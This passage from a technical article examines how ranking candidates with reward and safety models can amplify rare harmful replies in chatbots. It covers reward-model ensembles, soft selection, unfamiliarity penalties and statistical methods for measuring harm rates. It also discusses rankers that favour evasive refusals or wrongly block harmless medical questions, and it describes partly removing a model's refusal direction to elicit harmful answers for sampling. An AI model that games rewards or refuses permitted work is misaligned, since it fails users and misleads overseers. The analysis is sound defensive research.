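Meta used this reward to train the model. The same reward could select an unsafe response if a system used it to choose among finished candidates. Suppose that nobody has tagged the prompt, and that one candidate has a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold, so its reward is also 0.14. A harmless candidate with a high safety score and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05. The unsafe candidate wins because the rule lowers its score without rejecting it. Rejecting such candidates, as LaMDA did, prevents this.

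The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe replies in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. On prompts without a tag, the missed replies would have received a helpfulness score as if they were safe.

Researchers still use safety scores to choose among replies. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) tests best-of-n sampling with a combined safety reward on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models. Two other classifiers, Llama-Guard-2 and MD-judge, assess whether the resulting replies are safe. If those classifiers miss the same harmful replies as the reward, the evaluation will count those replies as safe.

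### Combining several reward models

One reward model may wildly overrate a reply that others would score correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined the scores of five models in three ways:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

The mean treats all the models equally, the minimum takes the most pessimistic one, and the last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they give these scores to three imaginary replies:

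| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, one model objects | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Harmful, no model objects | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean picks the second reply over the harmless one, while the other two formulas reject it. All three pick the last reply.

The researchers tested the formulas with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt and, like Gao and colleagues, measured true quality with a gold model. In another version, they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With flipped labels, true quality eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used the minimum or the penalty. At 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved on single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

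These gains depend on the models making different mistakes. Write the score of model $i$ as $V + C + E_i$, where $V$ is true quality, $C$ is an error common to all the models and $E_i$ is that model's own error. If the errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the mean of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. The other formulas can't remove $C$ either, because it raises every score, including the minimum, by the same amount and so doesn't change the disagreement.

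Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data from the same starting network, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. These differences are enough to expose errors that depend on chance, but if the raters liked confident medical advice, all five models would probably learn to score it highly. Models trained on different data by different teams would share fewer errors, though many public datasets overlap.

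Shared errors also limit how many candidates a team can safely use. By the earlier rule of thumb, selection starts to amplify harm at about 20 candidates if 5% of harmful replies get top scores. If an ensemble corrected four fifths of those mistakes, 1% of harmful replies would still get top scores, and the limit would rise to about 100. The experiment measured average quality, so it doesn't show how large this improvement would be for harmful replies.

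### Selecting less hard

A team that doesn't trust its ranker can rely on it less. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates, which also saves computing time. Another is soft best-of-n, which picks one of $n$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$ for a candidate that scores $r_i$. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. MILABOT's random policies worked the same way, with $1/\lambda$ as the temperature.

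To see what this does to harm, take the hypothetical ranker that put 95% of harmful replies in the bottom half and 5% in the top 0.1%, with a pool harm rate of 0.1%. Let the score be the candidate's percentile, from 0 to 1, and the pool be very large:

| $\lambda$ | Average percentile of selected reply | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.100% |
| 2 | 66 | 0.063% |
| 6 | 84 | 0.039% |
| 20 | 95 | 0.099% |
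| 100 | 99 | 0.476% |

Ordinary best-of-n would reach a harm rate of 5% in such a pool, so a moderate $\lambda$ prevents nearly all of the harm. But best-of-five does slightly better in this example, with an average percentile of 83 and a harm rate of 0.031%. Soft selection sends more replies from the bottom half, where this ranker correctly places most of the harmful ones. Random choice mainly helps when a system already has a large pool that it can't easily shrink.

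Someone still has to choose $n$ or $\lambda$. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a sample of replies that have both a proxy score and a true-quality score, perhaps from a slower and more accurate judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change expected true quality. For soft best-of-n, that setting satisfies

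$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_t(U), U) = 0,$$

where $U$ is the percentile of the selected reply and $r_t$ is its true quality. In other words, among the replies the system would send, a higher proxy score no longer goes with better quality. If the proxy always points the wrong way, the best setting is $\lambda = 0$.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates each time and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Its only setting is the average number of candidates, which can vary continuously, so a team can adjust selection more finely than with a whole number $n$. The method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, but this doesn't help if the proxy score does not reflect harm accurately.

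HedgeTune finds the setting that maximizes the average true-quality score, whatever that score measures. The published tests used another reward model as the true-quality score, and the setting that maximizes its average may still raise the harm rate. A team could instead score harmless replies as 1 and harmful ones as 0, but it would need a very large sample. If it labeled 12,600 replies from the hypothetical ranker's pool, it would expect about 13 harmful ones, with an average of 0.6 in the top slice. The top slice would contain no harmful replies 53% of the time. All the harmful replies in the sample would then be in the bottom half, and HedgeTune would return the strongest possible selection setting.

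### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

Instead of weakening all selection, a team can try to find the replies whose scores it should distrust. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of replies that look unlike those the generator usually writes. They call the method caution. It replaces the reward $\hat r$ with

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

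where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. $T$ is the output of one of the reward model's inner layers, and $P_\theta$ is a small network trained to predict that output on typical replies. The prediction is accurate for familiar kinds of text and poor for strange ones, so the squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Training $P_\theta$ takes prompts and generated replies, but no human labels.

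The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with up to 512 candidates per problem. The researchers trained the predictor on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then tried it on other problems from GSM8K, on harder math (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives accuracy at the best number of candidates, followed by accuracy at 512:

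| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Unfamiliarity penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on grade-school math. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar reply. Almost any alternative looks good compared with a reward model this unreliable, so the BigBench-Hard result is stronger evidence that the reward model was poor than that caution helps.

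Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompt specified an answer format, and one of the paper's examples is a long, wrong answer that ignored it. The reward model ranked this answer first of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. An unusual format is easy to detect, and in these tests it was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they didn't test this. Harmful replies can be familiar. "I agree" is among the most common replies in any conversation, so the penalty for unfamiliar replies would barely affect it, even after a bigoted remark. In a hybrid system, the penalty could even remove the safest candidate. If the predictor had learned only from neural replies, a prepared message for someone in distress might receive a larger penalty than a generated one. To prevent this, a team would need to train the predictor on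 replies from every source or exempt the reviewed templates from the penalty.

### Evasive replies and wrongful blocking

Ganguli and colleagues made assistants safer through selection, but those assistants often avoided harm by being evasive. A refusal is usually safe, so a ranker that scores only safety will tend to put it first, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. If a model refuses 10% of the time and the ranker always puts refusals first, choosing from 16 independent replies raises the refusal rate to 81%.

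A safety threshold favors refusals less than ranking by safety does, because a refusal gets no extra credit for being safer than another acceptable reply. But the quality score must then penalize empty answers. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and it scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. LaMDA's ranking formula also rewarded specificity, on which such a bot does badly.

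Stricter rules also block more harmless candidates. If five safety models each wrongly reject 5% of harmless replies, and their mistakes are independent, requiring all five to approve rejects 23% of harmless replies. A large pool usually contains another acceptable candidate. The problem is worse on subjects such as medicine or sexuality, where the models may reject every candidate and the user gets a fallback response to a reasonable question.

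Some researchers try to discourage curt refusals by rewarding friendliness. The training reward in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an unsafe reply −1, a basic safe reply 1.25 and a safe, friendly one 2.5. This makes sense when the judge can tell which replies are safe, but it would be risky as a ranking rule under uncertainty. If $q$ is the chance that a friendly reply is unsafe, its expected reward is

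$$2.5(1-q) - q = 2.5 - 3.5q.$$

That is above 1.25 whenever $q$ is below 36%, so a system that ranked candidates by expected reward would choose a friendly reply with a one-in-three chance of being unsafe over a plain refusal that was certain to be safe.

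## How to measure the effect of selection on rare harm

To measure the effect of selection, a team needs the candidates that the system rejected as well as a log of the replies that users received. The replies alone show how often the system is harmful, but not whether the ranker made harm more or less common.

### Logging the rejected candidates

For each turn, the log should hold the conversation so far and every candidate, with its source, its score, the filter's verdict and whether the system sent it. People then label every candidate from a random sample of turns as harmful or harmless. They see the conversation and one candidate at a time, in random order, without its score or source. A labeler who knew that the ranker had put a reply first might be more inclined to label it harmless, which would hide the errors the test is meant to find.

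*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, blinded its annotators in this way. They didn't know which model had written a reply, whether a defense was active or how an automatic judge had labeled the reply. Viola's labeled candidates are a partial precedent, but Viola's annotators judged general suitability and saw only candidates that had passed the guardrails.

Suppose the sample has $T$ turns, and turn $t$ has $K_t$ candidates. Let $y_{tk}$ be 1 if candidate $k$ is harmful and 0 if not, and let $s_t$ be the candidate the system sent. The pool harm rate and the harm rate of selected replies are then

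$$\hat p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k} y_{tk}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t y_{t s_t},$$

and $\hat P/\hat p$ estimates the amplification factor. Dividing by $K_t$ gives each turn equal weight. Without it, a turn with twelve candidates would count four times as much as a turn with three. Because people label the whole pool, the team can calculate what a random pick would have done without sending random replies to anyone.

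Recording which candidates the filter passes or rejects makes it possible to separate its effect from the ranker's. Suppose 0.40% of all candidates are harmful, 0.05% of those that pass the filter are harmful, and 0.09% of the replies sent are harmful. The whole system cuts the harm rate by more than three quarters, but the ranker nearly doubles the rate that remains after filtering. Priority responses belong in the overall harm rate but not in this comparison, because the ranker never scored them.

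The team should also calculate both rates for each source and each type of conversation, such as small talk, medical questions and insults. If 0.1% of a source's candidates are harmful but 0.5% of its selected replies are, the ranker is choosing that source's harmful candidates more often than its harmless ones. The team should choose the categories before seeing the results, because with enough categories one will look alarming by chance.

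### Predicting the harm rate for other pool sizes

The log covers only the pool sizes that the system used. To predict $P(n)$, the harm rate of the selected reply with $n$ candidates, a team can draw $N$ replies to one message from a single generator, label them all and sort them from lowest to highest score. If $y_i$ is the harm label of the $i$-th reply, the estimate is

$$\hat P(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, y_i .$$

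The denominator counts all the possible pools of $n$ replies. Reply $i$ wins in a pool only if the other $n-1$ replies come from the $i-1$ below it, and the numerator counts those pools. With five replies, of which the two lowest and the highest are harmful, the weights are:

| Rank, lowest first | Harmful? | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
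| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Estimated harm rate** | | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

A second candidate lowers the harm rate here because it usually outscores the two bad replies with the lowest scores. Further candidates raise the harm rate because they make the top-scoring reply, which is harmful, more likely to appear.

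The estimator comes from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions. Gao and colleagues used it for their best-of-n curves. The estimate equals the true value on average over repeated samples. The same labels also serve every $n$ up to $N$, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives as a reason to prefer this estimator to running the selection many times. Drawing the pools with replacement is less accurate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) reports that it underestimates the highest score on average. In the example, the top reply would get a weight of 0.49 at $n=3$ instead of 0.6.

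The calculation has to run separately for each message, with the results averaged afterwards. Ranking replies to different messages together would compare candidates that the system never chooses between.

For a mixed pool, the same counting works if the sources draw their candidates independently. Suppose source $a$ contributes $n_a$ of its $N_a$ labeled replies. A reply that ranks $r$-th within source $a$, and outscores $m_b$ of the labeled replies from each other source $b$, gets the weight

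$$\frac{\binom{r-1}{n_a-1}}{\binom{N_a}{n_a}}\prod_{b\ne a}\frac{\binom{m_b}{n_b}}{\binom{N_b}{n_b}}.$$

If a template scores between the third and fourth of the five replies above and competes with two of them, it wins 30% of the time. The fourth reply wins another 30% and the fifth wins 40%.

At large $n$ the estimate rests on very few labels. Suppose a team uses the earlier hypothetical ranker, which puts 5% of harmful replies in the top 0.1%, and labels 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages. If the pool harm rate is 0.1%, about 100 of those 100,000 replies would be harmful. But the estimate for $n=100$ uses only the top reply to each message, and only about five of those 1,000 replies would be harmful. That gives a 95% interval from 0.16% to 1.16%, which suggests amplification, but the factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 12.

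### Why ordinary tests miss the effect

If a system's harm rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no harmful responses in $n$ independent turns is $(1-p)^n$. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that at $p = 0.1\%$, this probability falls below 5% only once the test reaches 2,995 turns. A test of 3,000 turns with no harmful responses therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.1%.

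A clean result also can't rule out amplification. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exact intervals for rare harm often have a lower limit of zero. If the harm rates for the pool and the selected replies both lie between zero and 0.1%, their ratio could be almost anything.

Comparing two versions of a system takes much more data. To tell harm rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

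$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

turns. Kaur's figure for telling 1% from 0.5% is 4,670. For 0.2% and 0.1%, the formula gives about 23,500 turns for each version.

Labeling every candidate in each pool reduces the number of turns needed. Suppose each pool has seven candidates, 0.1% of candidates are harmful and no pool has more than one harmful candidate. In 12,300 turns, about 86 pools would include a harmful candidate. A ranker that ignored harm would send about 12 of those candidates, and one that doubled the harm rate would send about 25. This test has roughly the same 80% power as the test comparing two versions, with half as many turns as that test needs for each version. But it takes about 86,000 labels, compared with 47,000 for the two-version test.

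These figures assume independent turns, but turns from one conversation share a user and often a topic, so harmful responses tend to cluster. The standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of turns per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 turns and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The team would need about 68,000 turns for each version instead of 23,500, and a test of 3,000 turns that found no harm would count as only about 1,000 independent turns. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modeling the clustering directly when calculating an interval.

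It also matters whether a test counts prompts or answers. Users receive answers, so the rate of harmful answers is the one that matters to them. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 found that 4 of 328 test prompts produced an answer rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so, as Kaur points out, readers can't tell from the published figures how many answers were harmful.

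Tests of average quality can miss rare harmful replies at any sample size. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested best-of-n on 1,000 prompts from movie reviews. The average true quality of the selected reply rose with the number of candidates, but the number of unacceptable replies that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Some of that increase may have occurred because the reward model accepted more replies overall, including good ones.

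### The same request, 10,000 times

Many safety tests draw a single answer to each request, which can miss harm that appears only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each request, they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model picks the most likely next word at every step, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

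| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages are shares of requests. A request counts toward the 74.0% even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless, so the figure doesn't mean the model usually complied.

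An automatic judge labeled the answers, and some of the increase may come from its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request. The study also had no ranker. It shows that harmful candidates can exist where a quick test finds none, but a ranker might reject all of them.

Drawing a few more answers per prompt isn't enough to measure rare harm. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and recommended drawing at least three answers per prompt. That may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but a prompt with one harmful answer in 20 still counts as safe under a majority verdict.

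### Sampling from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model, draw answers from it, and correct for how much more likely it was to write them. To make this version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it while the model writes. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

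$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the altered model does so once in ten, with every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as before. In 500 draws, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers, and each counts as 0.001. Their total of 0.05, divided by 500, gives the original model's correct rate of 0.01%. In 500 draws from the original model, you would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

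In the tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions.

The correction fails when the altered model rarely writes some kind of harm that the original writes. Suppose half of the 0.01% comes from answers that politely agree with a bigoted user, and the alteration makes these five times rarer. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model has only a 0.5% chance of containing one. The estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will show that anything is missing. If one does appear, it counts as five answers and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Angell and colleagues reduce such mismatches by blending the two models and by letting the original model finish answers that the altered one began. They choose the settings that best fit a sample of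 harmful answers, so a kind of harm that never appears in that sample can't influence the choice.

The method estimates the harm rate of one reply, but a team could extend it to estimate $P(n)$ by multiplying each term in the sum by the selection weight $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the reply's percentile in the ranking. The team can compute the percentiles from ordinary replies, which are easy to collect because they don't need harm labels. Angell and colleagues didn't test this extension, and for large $n$ a small error in a percentile near the top would change the estimate a lot. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work for templates, retrieved text or a model the team can use only through an outside service.

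### Predicting the first unsafe reply

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many replies a model will produce to a prompt before one is unsafe. For many prompts, finding out would take more draws than is practical. They adapt survival analysis, which medical researchers use to handle the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

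The researchers first train a model to predict from a prompt how many replies must be drawn to get an unsafe one, using 500 replies to each training prompt. They then check its predictions on other prompts. Drawing the predicted number of replies for all of these would take too much compute, so they sample prompt $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and count each sampled prompt as $1/\pi_i$ prompts. They choose the probabilities that minimize the average of $1/\pi_i$ within the compute budget. As long as no probability reaches 1, a prompt that needs four times as many draws is half as likely to be sampled. Finally, they lower the predictions until unsafe replies arrive earlier than predicted for at most an estimated 10% of prompts.

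The method gives a lower bound on the number of draws needed to get the first unsafe reply to a new prompt, without generating any replies. The bound should hold for about 90% of new prompts. In a test with 99,442 sentence openings and about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B, the actual share stayed close to 90%.

If the predicted number is larger than a system's pool, the pool will probably contain no unsafe candidate, so the ranker can do little damage. But the 90% applies to all prompts together. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for prompts chosen because their predictions are high, which are the prompts a team would be most inclined to treat as safe.

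### When the harm labels are wrong

Few teams can afford people to label 86,000 candidates, so most will want an automatic judge. If the judge recognizes a share $q_1$ of harmful replies and a share $q_0$ of harmless ones, the rate it reports is

$$p_{\text{judge}} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of replies in the pool and 0.2% of selected replies are harmful, the judge will flag 1.09% of the pool and 1.18% of the selected replies. The flagged rate rises by only 8%, even though selection has doubled the rate of harm.

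Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{p_{\text{judge}}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This works well when harm is common, but when harm is rare, small errors in $q_0$ greatly distort the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless replies and the team believes it flags 1%, the team will estimate a true rate of 0.1% as 0.21%. Measuring a false-positive rate near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 hand-labeled harmless replies, so using the judge then saves little work.

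Real judges can be much worse. In *SARSteer*, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. *SARSteer* argues that because the judge tends to flag too many replies rather than too few, it can only understate the benefit of the defense being tested. That would follow if the judge made the same errors with and without the defense.

A team should measure the judge's errors separately on selected and rejected candidates. The candidates the ranker selects differ in style from the rest of the pool, so the judge may be more accurate on one group than the other, and a single correction for its errors could then reverse the comparison. Fiedler (2026) reports such a reversal between two models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other,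 and applying the same correction to both made the more accurate model appear less accurate.

Judges also have trouble with particular kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on replies to attempted attacks and found them only slightly better than chance. Those replies were harder to judge than average, because all of them had already fooled or convinced another judge. Even so, using a second judge is a risky way to settle doubtful cases, since on some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

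A compromise that takes less work is to have people check every candidate the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates are harmful and the judge misses ten. If people check 2,000 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged candidates, they have about an 18% chance of finding any of the ten, and each one they find counts as about 50 in the estimate. The estimate will usually be 90 harmful candidates and occasionally 140 or more. It would help to sample more heavily from unflagged candidates with high scores, because the system is most likely to send those.

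### Conversations unlike those in the log

Angell and colleagues' main test consisted of harmful requests, and Davidov and colleagues took their prompts from a collection designed to measure toxicity, so neither study of repeated sampling used ordinary chat. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real users' messages and found the requests about three times as similar to one another as to the messages. A harm rate from such tests can't substitute for the rate in a socialbot's conversations, which could be higher or lower.

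Even small changes in wording can change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rephrasing. The researchers could still use one part of the rephrased requests to predict the highest risk in the other. But they split the requests at random, so both parts probably contained rephrasings of the same question, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new users' requests.

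If the new conversations differ from the logged ones only in their mix of known types, a team can reweight its results. Suppose people in distress account for 1% of logged turns, and the harm rate is 2% for those turns and 0.05% for the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.07%. In an app where people in distress account for 3% of turns, it would be about 0.11%. Reweighting cannot estimate the harm rate for types of conversation missing from the log.

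A new ranker also changes how conversations develop. The team can score logged candidates with it to see which reply it would have sent at a given turn, but the logs don't show how users would have responded to a different reply. To measure effects that build up over a conversation, the team has to randomly assign real users to the two rankers. A live test large enough to distinguish harmful-reply rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would send those users about 70 harmful replies, so the team should compare the rankers on logged candidates first.
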